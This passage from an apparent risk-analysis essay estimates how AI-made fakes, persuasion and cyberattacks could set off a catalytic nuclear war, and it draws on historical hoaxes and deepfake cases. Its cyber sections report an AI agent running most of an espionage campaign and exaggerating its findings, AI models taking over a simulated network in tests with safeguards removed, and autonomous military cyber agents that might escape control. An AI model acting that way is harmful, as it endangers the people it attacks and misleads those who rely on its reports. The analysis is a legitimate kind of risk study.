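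With everything tuned for persuasion, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. Small groups could achieve part of this effect with a small, freely downloadable model. Adding software that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies raised such a model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024.

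These numbers are hard to apply to a provocation. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a machine. Most disinformation is something people read or watch, and bigger models may not make it much more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, a 2024 experiment with 25,982 Americans and 24 models, found that the persuasiveness of written messages was close to a ceiling as models grew. Newer systems might do better, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, from 2026, criticises earlier studies for relying on older models or a single family of them. But all these experiments measure opinions on policy, whereas a provoker needs somebody to believe that an event has happened, such as a missile landing, which people don't come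 to believe through good arguments.

### The case that supply was never the problem

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued early on that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, very active minority with strong partisan views or a distrust of institutions does most of the reading and sharing. More supply changes little because these people already find as much as they want, and AI doesn't give anyone more time to read.

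They gave a similar answer about quality. People have been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop for decades, and fact-checkers struggled less with deepfakes than with crude edits and old pictures given new captions. If a miscaptioned photograph already deceives people, a perfect video adds little. AI also helps honest journalists, and reliable news has such a large lead that AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehood 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news to close the gap. The main obstacle to tailoring messages to individuals was the cost of reaching them, which AI hardly reduces.

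In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the 2024 elections had borne out their skepticism, which draws on decades of research showing that mass persuasion rarely works. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Schroeder and colleagues, who are much more worried about AI, concede that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts.

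This case is strong for campaigns aimed at the general public, and the AI companies' reports support it. Operators whose content cost almost nothing to produce still got only a handful of views unless they used an audience someone else had built. The main weakness, which Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge, is that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, three of the nine nuclear states, don't fit that description.

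### Why a crisis may be different

The sceptics' evidence is about ordinary times and large audiences. In a military crisis, the audience may be half a dozen officials and the people who brief them. One false report that reaches the defence minister at the wrong moment can matter even if the average person sees little false content. There is also demand for such reports, because officials are desperate for news and it is their job to read it.

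Reliable information is also scarcer. *Riot starter* (Stockwell, 2026) warns that people who want to spread confusion or incite violence can exploit the gap between an event and the first reliable account of it. Herb Lin, an analyst quoted in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), thinks AI could overload intelligence analysts with false material while shortening the time leaders have to decide. The volume of fakes matters even if no single one is convincing. If ten analysts can each check six reports in an hour and 600 arrive in that time, nine-tenths go unchecked, and these may include a true report that would have settled the matter.

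Distribution gets easier too. A provoker who wants to reach six people can do it without followers, using a phone number, a hijacked account or a journalist who is too rushed to check. People also accept claims about events more readily than arguments. Simon and Altay note in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that almost everybody accepted within hours that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, because the journalists they trusted all reported it. A forger who could exploit that trust would not have to overcome years of partisan loyalty.

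The evidence for this reply is much thinner than the evidence for the sceptics. Lin's argument rests on three hypothetical scenarios, and none of the persuasion experiments tested officials under pressure. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a senior American special operations officer's warning that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict, but this is a professional judgment, not a measurement. Officials also have satellites, radar and the means to call the other side, which newspaper readers lack. The sceptics' point about crude fakes also still applies, as the 2008 call to Pakistan's president showed.

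### The liar's dividend

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when forgeries are common enough that they can dismiss true evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of one of her rallies. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), a viral post cited the lack of a reflection of the crowd on the side of Harris's plane as proof, but the plane was angled away from the crowd.

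Convincing AI fakes might lead a government to dismiss a hostile rival's true denial. Suppose one country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is taking nuclear missiles out of storage. The rival isn't, and to calm things down it releases a video of the storage site with its doors shut. If a country that was moving missiles would have had only a 10% chance of producing such a video, the viewer's suspicion should fall from 50% to about 9%. If AI raises that chance to 50%, the same video should lower suspicion only to about 33%. A leader's recorded promise to hold back, or a phone call in a familiar voice, could become less convincing in the same way.

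Doubt also protects people, since a government that distrusts all video will distrust a forged declaration of war. But this protection may not offset the danger that doubt creates. Raising the alert level feels prudent to an army even when a threat is doubtful, while acting on a doubtful reassurance means lowering its guard. Officers who distrust videos of both kinds may therefore still move closer to war.

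Simon, Altay and Mercier question how much of this is due to AI. They write that there is only limited evidence that crying fake works, and that politicians did it before current AI tools existed. They think its success depends more on partisanship and on how far people already trust the speaker. This is less reassuring for nuclear rivals, who start with very little trust in each other. A research review of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, cited by Simon and Altay, found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Governments can limit the damage by keeping channels that do not depend on recordings, such as the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies' operations chiefs.

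### What this does to the estimate

Cheaper content and translation should raise A, the number of serious attempts. The rise is probably much smaller than the fall in the price of a fake, because AI has done little to help anyone reach decision-makers. Reasonable guesses range from no change to a tripling.

AI has barely changed S, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for campaigns aimed at the public. For deceptions aimed directly at officials in a crisis, AI could have raised S through better forgeries or lowered it by making officials more suspicious, and nobody has measured either effect on them.

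The liar's dividend means that AI can also change E, the chance that a successful deception leads to nuclear war, by making true reassurances harder to believe. The simpler formula, in which AI affects only A and S, therefore leaves something out. AI's contribution becomes:

(A₁ × S₁ × E₁ − A₀ × S₀ × E₀) × X

If AI doubled A, cut S by a quarter and raised E by a tenth, the risk from provocation would be 2 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 1.65 times what it was without AI. If suspicion of recordings cut S by half instead, the risk would be only 1.1 times as high. None of this evidence bears on X, the chance that a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe.

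## Cyberattacks that could be blamed on a rival

A government can expose a forged video by checking whether the event it shows took place. That check doesn't work for a cyberattack blamed on a rival, because the power cut or the intrusion into the defence ministry's network is real and only the claim about who did it is false. Calling the other government would have settled the matter in Islamabad in 2008, but it helps much less here, because a rival would deny the attack just as firmly whether or not it was responsible.

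Attribution, or finding out who was behind an attack, is also slow. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that investigators' conclusions become more accurate and confident with time, which they may not have in a crisis. In February 1998 the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States, and nobody had tried to frame Iraq. A provoker might likewise need only to stay anonymous during a crisis, if the victim is ready to blame the rival it expects to fight.

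### The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics

Some attackers also leave evidence that points to another country. On 9 February 2018, a cyberattack disabled the website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and the stadium's wireless network as the opening ceremony began. Some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians restored the systems by the next morning.

Parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and some analysts blamed North Korea. It was a plausible suspect because it had nuclear weapons and was still formally at war with the host, South Korea. But within about a month, researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, showed that someone had forged one of the main clues. By then, American officials had told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In October 2020 the United States charged officers of that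 service, and Britain said they had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia denied involvement.

The likeliest motive was revenge for the ban on Russia's team over doping, with North Korea blamed as cover, so this was probably not an attempt at catalytic war. The case shows that false evidence can mislead experts temporarily. A month is quick for such an investigation, but the alarm over the hoax call to Pakistan's president lasted only about a day. South Korea could wait because the damage was small and its relations with the North were improving.

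### Spying or preparing to strike

A victim that identifies an intruder may still not know what the intruder wants. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, explains that a powerful cyberattack usually needs months of preparation inside the target's network. That preparation looks much like spying to the victim. An intruder can also change purpose without any visible sign. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a large blackout in Ukraine in 2015 were at first only gathering information.

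A government that breaks into a rival's network only to spy can't easily prove that was its purpose, and it has good reason not to try, since admitting to the intrusion would end it. Governments search their networks hardest during a crisis, so they are most likely to find an old intrusion just when they are readiest to see it as the first stage of an attack. A provoker might therefore not have to damage anything, because an intrusion that the victim discovers and blames on its rival could be enough.

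### Entanglement

Finding an intruder is most dangerous in a network connected with nuclear weapons. Many such networks also serve conventional forces, a form of what Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls "entanglement". American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but can also help defend against conventional ones. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have a strong incentive to attack the early-warning system to weaken that defense, and the United States might think the attack was the start of a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

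Another mechanism involves US plans to limit damage to the United States in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they can be fired. If US leaders feared losing the communications and sensors needed for this, they might feel pressure to act while they still could. Acton believes that such an operation would almost certainly fail against China or Russia, but that leaders might not realize this in time.

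Cyber operations make these mistakes easier. In the 2020 essay, Acton describes three ways in which a government could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack:

- It mistakes spying for an attack.
- Malicious software aimed at conventional forces spreads by accident to nuclear systems.
- A third party breaks in, and the government blames the rival it is already confronting.

Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones would help, but some nuclear states, perhaps all of them, have not tried to isolate their nuclear systems. Every nuclear state except Britain also has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these link the two kinds of network.

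The third of these mistakes would produce a catalytic war, but Acton thinks it would happen by accident. For instance, North Korea might be spying on American nuclear networks for its own purposes when a crisis breaks out between the United States and Russia. Acton dismisses as absurd the Cold War fear that China would deliberately set the superpowers against each other, because China would have suffered too. This is consistent with the restraints on states described earlier. An apocalyptic group would have the motive to start such a war deliberately, but in 2020 Acton thought it was unclear whether terrorists could acquire the skills to interfere with nuclear weapons.

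### What AI has changed

AI now supplies hacking skills. In November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group responsible was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that did not work.

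The tools have improved quickly since then. In an April 2026 letter, reported in Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, British ministers warned that attacks no longer depended on a small pool of highly skilled criminals. Government-backed tests suggested that AI's abilities in this field were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. If that pace lasted, they would grow eightfold in a year, compared with just under threefold at the earlier rate.

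By autumn the effect was visible in real attacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less, partly because they could use cheap open models. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave a typical attacker no capabilities beyond those already within reach. The attacks were also easy to detect, and ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all of those the NCSC had seen.

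A week later, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute gave a less reassuring result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two Astra models devised new techniques during the runs. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

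The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI says the version on sale has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report on the test, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The test therefore shows what a tool much like one on the market can do without its safeguards, and an ordinary subscriber can't get that much from it. If open models reach the same level, their users will be able to remove the safeguards themselves.

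The intrusion's 15-hour duration may matter more to a provoker than its $168 cost. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* argued in 2020 that an attacker who waited for a crisis to begin would almost certainly have started too late. An intrusion that takes less than a day would fit within a crisis as short as the three-day attack on Mumbai. But a simulated company is a poor stand-in for a military network, and nobody has published a comparable test on a military one.

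AI's effect on attribution is mixed. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups both use Artex, an AI hacking tool, so traces of it are weak evidence of who was using it. In early December 2026, American officials increasingly suspected that hackers affiliated with China had used Artex to enter several government systems, including an unclassified one at the CIA. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that US agencies had not publicly confirmed this and that China rejected the allegation. In Britain, many online benefits services were still down five days after an AI-assisted attack on the ministry responsible for them, and the government had not said who did it. Investigators may even have to consider that nobody ordered an intrusion. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026 that their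 own models had caused security incidents.

AI companies' records of how people use their tools can help investigators, as they did with the 2025 campaign, but hackers who run an open model themselves leave no such records.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to force

No cyberattack has yet started a war, which suggests that they do not easily provoke one. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* summarises research based on past incidents, surveys and simulated crises, which finds little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. The usual explanation is that most attacks do too little damage to be worth fighting over. Lonergan, in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, adds that secrecy can reduce the pressure on a government to retaliate and give it time to think, if it can plausibly leave the attack unexplained. Governments may also avoid using a hidden intrusion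 for an attack because they could lose the information it gives them.

Recent events mostly fit this pattern. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that Britain and EU countries blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. Poland is a NATO member, but its allies did not respond with force. In the war between the United States and Iran, the bombing came before a sharp rise in Iran-backed cyberattacks on the United States, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026).

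The number of past incidents gives a rough upper limit on the chance that an ordinary state-linked cyberattack leads to war. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That is about 150 state-linked incidents in one nuclear power in one year, none of which led to war. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is unlikely to be above 3/*n*. Here that limit is 3/150, or 2%, and ten such years would lower it to 0.2%.

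### Whether the record would hold for nuclear systems

The same rule sets no useful limit on the risk from an intrusion into a nuclear warning network during a confrontation between great powers, because *n*, the number of publicly known cases, is at or near zero. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* finds a similar problem in the research as a whole, since the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed cyber forces in the mid-2000s, and simulations with American participants are a poor substitute. Even Lonergan, who is generally sceptical about escalation, makes an exception for threats to nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which governments control nuclear weapons.

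That exception makes sense, partly because the explanation that cyberattacks do too little damage doesn't apply when the victim fears losing its ability to retaliate. Secrecy may also stop being calming. Acton points out that a government that doubts its ability to detect an attack could conclude that one is under way with no sign of it, or blame hackers when an old component fails. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly allowed for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on these systems. A government that plans to launch on warning would also have only minutes to find out what was wrong.

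But nuclear networks have backups and are probably among the best protected anywhere, so fewer provokers could get into them. Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for a nuclear arsenal fanciful, and thinks an attack could at most delay the arsenal's use. Leaders who understood this could wait for the investigators, as Schelling hoped they would. It is less certain that they do understand it, since Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable their own country's system is. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* says that AI may strengthen defence as well as attack, but also warns that an attack on command and control could weaken confidence in deterrence.

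Cyberattacks therefore need more than one value of E, the chance of escalation to nuclear war. For an attack on a power grid or a ministry in calm times, the record supports a very low value. For an intrusion into nuclear command and control during a crisis, E could be many times higher, but far fewer people could attempt such an intrusion.

### Could a cyberattack threaten survival by itself?

If 80,000 Hours is right, a cyberattack would most likely threaten humanity's survival by setting off another danger, such as nuclear war. An attack is more likely to start a nuclear war by frightening a government into firing its own weapons than by letting hackers fire them.

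*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states will build AI agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies without human control. These agents could be catastrophic in themselves if they escaped, because software can copy itself and never runs out of fuel. But the paper's threshold for a catastrophe is about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, far below an existential catastrophe. The paper is also about military systems that nobody can stop, rather than existing AI tools misused to provoke a war.

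A cyberattack could directly end humanity's prospects only if it disabled essential services almost everywhere and kept them down until recovery became impossible. Attackers have had to tailor their work to each target, which is one obstacle. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that the code that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges could not have been used against North Korea's. AI weakens this obstacle, since a thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000. Repair is a harder obstacle to remove, because people can often run equipment without the computers. After the 2015 blackout, Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by operating switches manually.

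A cyberattack would be more dangerous if it coincided with another disaster. For example, long blackouts after a nuclear war could stop survivors from distributing food and make recovery less likely. But the nuclear war would still be the main danger.

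## Whether fakes have misled leaders and militaries

A forged video or a planted intrusion can start a war only if somebody with authority believes it and acts on it. Serious attempts to start a war this way have been too rare to give a direct measure of S, the chance that one gets that far. The best available guide is how ministers and soldiers have reacted to the many other fabrications that reached them, most of them made for smaller aims than war.

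### A nuclear threat on Twitter

Pakistan put its air force on alert after the hoax call of 2008. In 2016, a much cruder fake fooled its defence minister. According to NDTV, a website called AWD News published a story on 20 December that year in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* notes that the story quoted Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the job in May. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) adds that the story's first paragraph contradicted its headline.

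On the 23rd Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry tweeted back the next day that Ya'alon had never made the threat, according to TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*. None of these reports mentions any movement of troops or weapons, and nobody seems to have established who wrote the story or why.

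Asif could have found out in a minute that Ya'alon was no longer in office. It is worrying that a defence minister made a nuclear threat without checking, but a tweet commits its author to very little. He could not have ordered a launch by himself, because a committee under the prime minister controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel are also more than 2,000 kilometres apart, so neither had nearby troop movements to mistake for the start of an attack. A similar story about India, published during a week of shelling in Kashmir, would have been more dangerous.

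### Fakes in wartime

Three weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It spread quickly on Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. Zelensky's office, which had warned before the war about this kind of fake, disowned it immediately (Brookings, 2023). Meta and YouTube removed copies, and Wired's Tom Simonite thought Zelensky's fame, clear position and quick response also helped limit its effect (Mind Matters, 2022). Gizmodo reported tens of thousands of shares of this video and another in which Vladimir Putin announced peace. Nobody has proved who made the Zelensky video. There are no reports of a Ukrainian unit surrendering because of it, and soldiers who saw it could ask their officers whether the order was real.

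The false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which circulated on 22 May 2023, led some traders to sell shares. Reality Defender's *A Deepfake Shocks the Market, RD on CNBC, and A Superintelligence Warning* says that accounts with paid verification badges shared it, that millions of people saw it and that markets temporarily lost billions of dollars. The NATO Defense College Foundation writes that the image briefly crashed the stock market, but this is an exaggeration, since the main American share index fell by about 0.3% and soon recovered. The local fire department denied the explosion within about half an hour. Traders had good reason to sell before checking, because they could lose money by waiting and could easily buy the shares back. The American armed forces did not have to rely on the picture, because thousands of their own people were in the building.

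The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a harder test, because two nuclear powers were already firing missiles at each other. In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that the country had lost two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people watched it, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim before fact-checkers showed the video was fake. Much of the other false material involved no AI. People passed off old footage and video-game clips as combat, and Indian television channels wrongly reported that India's navy had attacked Karachi. No public evidence shows that either government ordered a strike because of false material, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

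AI-made material was more common in the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict*, cites a New York Times count of more than 110 different AI-made posts in two weeks, with millions of views. Some videos showed the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire. President Trump accused Iran of using AI to exaggerate its successes. These videos had little chance of deceiving the US Navy, which knew the condition of its own ship. Rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead were harder to dispel, because some people claimed that his address denying them was AI-generated.

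Another fake from that war came closer to what a catalytic provoker would want. In March an American submarine sank an Iranian warship that had just taken part in an exercise hosted by India, killing at least 87 sailors. Days later a video appeared in which India's army chief, Upendra Dwivedi, seemed to say that India had given Israel the ship's exact location. Decensored News, in *Deepfake Alert*, traces it to a real interview posted on YouTube only a day before, to which the forger had added false audio. Millions of people watched it. Nobody has publicly identified the forger, and there is no sign that Iran's government acted on the video. But it gave Iran a grievance against India, fit what many people already suspected, and was made quickly enough that a forger could do the same in the middle of a crisis.

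### What leaders share and whom they answer

Some leaders of nuclear powers have shared AI-made material. In November 2026 President Trump posted an AI-generated video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway. *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (Willis, 2026) reports that the clip had been on TikTok since April and that fact-checkers had already identified it as AI-made. A few days after the 2025 ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called his country's air force the king of the skies. He was citing an image of a front page that the newspaper had never printed.

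Sharing a video doesn't prove that a leader believes it, since people also share things because they like them. Dar probably did believe the front page, which flattered his side. Both cases suggest that unchecked material from social media can reach leaders without passing through the officials who brief them. A provoker could exploit that, although much more would have to happen before one leader's mistaken belief led to an order to attack.

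Impostors have also contacted officials directly. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who then chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin knew Kuleba, but became suspicious only when the caller began asking strange questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts failed.

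In at least the first case, the imitation worked well enough, and the caller gave himself away by what he asked. Tucker reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told an audience in August 2026 that the command's own staff had played pranks with deepfakes, and that anyone not in on the joke probably couldn't have told they were fake.

### False victories in Ukraine

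A different kind of fake, from inside a nuclear power's army, seems to have had more effect on that army. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, counted at least 35 videos suspected of AI alteration between June and August 2026 that showed Russian soldiers raising flags in places Russia had not captured (*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, 2026). Detection software flagged at least ten with high confidence. The forgers added invented soldiers to real footage of the right village, so checking the location did not expose the fake.

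ISW thinks that individual units and bloggers made most of the videos, and that some units may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met their deadlines. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* quotes a pro-war Russian channel's account of a commander who hid lost ground from his superiors for a long time by sending them such videos. They reportedly caught him because a soldier's legs in one video did not touch the ground.

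In October field commanders told Putin that they had taken the town of Dobropillya, and he announced its capture. Nearly three weeks later Ukrainian troops still held it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation. One of the newspaper's sources said a colonel boasts to a general, who boasts to the next general, until the claim reaches Putin. The army then plans its next orders as if it held the ground. ComplexDiscovery reports a Ukrainian general's claim that Russian units had falsely reported taking the city of Kostyantynivka, then attacked it to make the report true.

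If that general is right, false reports led directly to armed attacks. But he was fighting those units. The war was also already under way, and the attackers knew the reports were false. Officers lied to their superiors long before AI, and nobody has shown that a video, rather than an ordinary false report, persuaded Putin. Putin may not have been persuaded at all, since ISW believes the Kremlin deliberately exaggerates its gains to make victory look inevitable.

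### The NATO experiment

The most direct evidence that a deepfake can make officers order an attack comes from an experiment NATO ran in late 2025. The only detailed account is *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by Rauschenbach, who heads public sector business at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection tools. Rauschenbach ends the article by urging armed forces to adopt such tools.

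The participants were experienced operational-level planners, who turn a war's aims into campaigns. They worked through a fictional crisis with trusted analytical tools and detailed, verified reports, which indicated no imminent threat. Reality Defender added hostile AI tools and deepfakes, including a fabricated news video. Under time pressure, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action because of that one video.

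Rauschenbach says this proved that even the most skilled personnel were vulnerable. The published details can't support so broad a conclusion, because they don't include the number of planners, how many of them believed the video, what action they ordered or whether they could phone anyone to check. If the planners decided as a group, the experiment produced only one observation, however many people took part. The article also mentions no comparison group that received the same reports without the video. People in a military exercise expect something to happen, so some planners might have ordered action anyway. A third group, given the same false news as a written report, would have shown whether the deepfake was any more effective than text.

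NATO's own accounts don't settle these questions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) describes a September event in Portugal that included an experiment on how AI influences the decisions of operators and commanders. Three companies from France, Britain and the United States took part, with eight supporting experts. This may be the same experiment, since Reality Defender is American, but NATO names no company and gives no result. The series ended in Istanbul in October. Neither Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) nor *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025), from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, mentions deepfakes.

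Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats Reality Defender's account without an independent check. It also concludes that war planners are no better than anyone else at detecting deepfakes, though the company reported no such comparison.

The result is still plausible, because the planners faced a frightening video, a deadline and duller evidence pointing the other way, and Asif reacted to much less. But the organisers had put the video in front of the planners, whereas a real provoker would first have to get one to them. Reality Defender itself wrote in an undated article that deepfakes had so far caused no tragic misunderstandings within armed forces. It mainly credited protected communications and the chain of command.

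NATO teams did somewhat better in a 2026 exercise described by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Ukrainian specialists played the attackers, combining power cuts, flooding and a banking failure with AI-generated social media campaigns. The NATO teams narrowly won, protecting critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios. But their task was to keep services running, so the exercise did not test whether a fake could make them attack somebody.

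### From belief to an order

Fakes can reach the public fairly easily. The Zelensky, Pentagon and Dwivedi fakes all had large audiences but changed very little, because the people who made military decisions had better sources. In November 2024, millions of people heard a fake recording in which Trump seemed to threaten to arrest Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Canadian officials could call Washington to check it, and the NATO Association of Canada notes that governments did not treat it as a diplomatic threat.

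An official is more likely to believe a fake that seems plausible and comes through a channel that usually carries real messages. The 2008 phone call to Zardari and the reports to Putin met both conditions. Good AI imitation helps a faker meet them, but so does a position inside the organisation. False good news also tends to go uncorrected for longer than a false threat, because fewer people want to disprove it. Israel corrected Asif within a day, whereas Russian officers had strong reasons not to correct Putin.

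An order to use force usually requires several people to accept the same story. Suppose four officers must each believe a false report before anyone fires, and each has a 50% chance of believing it. If they judge it independently, all four believe it about 6% of the time. If the last three simply trust the first, all four believe it half the time. A chain of command therefore protects well against a video from an unknown source, which each officer has reason to doubt, but badly against a report that starts with a trusted colleague, as the falsely reported victories in Ukraine suggest.

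The officers must also think waiting is worse than acting in error. That was true of the share traders in 2023 and, by design, of the planners in the NATO experiment. It wasn't true of Asif, who could threaten Israel without doing anything else. Much wartime deception is meant to make people wait. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) lists "decision paralysis" among the aims of cognitive warfare, its term for attacks on how people and machines think. Delay is probably easier to cause than an attack, because confused officers only have to do nothing. Russia's skill at creating doubt is therefore weak evidence that somebody could trick a government into firing.

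### The cases nobody hears about

The public record of fakes is biased in both directions. Fact-checkers publicise the fakes they expose, while a government that acted on one has reason to keep quiet, which makes deception look less successful than it is. But the public mostly hears of hoax calls that succeed, like the one in 2008, which makes deception look more successful.

For example, suppose that provokers have tried to deceive officials 20 times and succeeded four times, a success rate of 20%. If the public learns about half of the failures and a quarter of the successes, it hears of eight failures and one success, an apparent success rate of 11%. If it learns about every success but only one failure in eight, it hears of four successes and two failures, an apparent rate of 67%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

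If fakes have misled governments without the public finding out, they are more likely to have caused military alerts than wars. Governments can conceal an alert for decades, but not a war between nuclear powers, and the known wars between such powers have well-documented causes. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 because Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and in 2025 after gunmen had killed 26 people there. Fakes may have influenced decisions during those conflicts, but they are unlikely to have started them.

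The United States may also be finding fewer attempts than it used to. A former State Department official told Tucker that "we are largely flying blind," saying that the offices that once tracked foreign influence no longer exist and that analysts have learned studying it won't help their careers.

S is close to zero for a fake aimed only at the public. For one that reaches officials directly in a crisis, S depends on what counts as acting. The 2008 call succeeded if raising an alert is enough, but if only an attack counts, no known attempt to set two nuclear powers against each other has succeeded. The total risk is the same under either definition, as long as E, the chance of escalation to nuclear war, is measured from the same event. For example, if 20% of attempts caused an alert and a tenth of those alerts led to an attack, S would be 20% counting alerts and 2% counting only attacks,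 but E would be ten times as high when counting only attacks.

The first definition is easier to use because there is at least one case to draw on. A guess of 5% to 30% would fit the evidence if serious attempts include those that operators and aides stop. That guess rests mainly on cases without AI, since neither of the two fakes that made a nuclear-armed government react to a supposed threat, in 2008 and 2016, used AI.

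## From a false belief to the use of nuclear weapons

The 2008 hoax call put Pakistan's air force on alert for about a day. An alert like that leads to nuclear war only if the people in charge of nuclear weapons decide to use them. These people have their own sensors and procedures, so E, the chance that a successful deception leads to nuclear war, depends on how well those work against deliberate deception.

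### How an American president would decide

The United States watches for missile attacks with satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars, which detect the missile itself some minutes later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the warning system draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, a practice known as dual phenomenology. This protects against any fault that affects only one kind of sensor. For example, a bright reflection that causes a false alarm from a satellite won't show up on radar.

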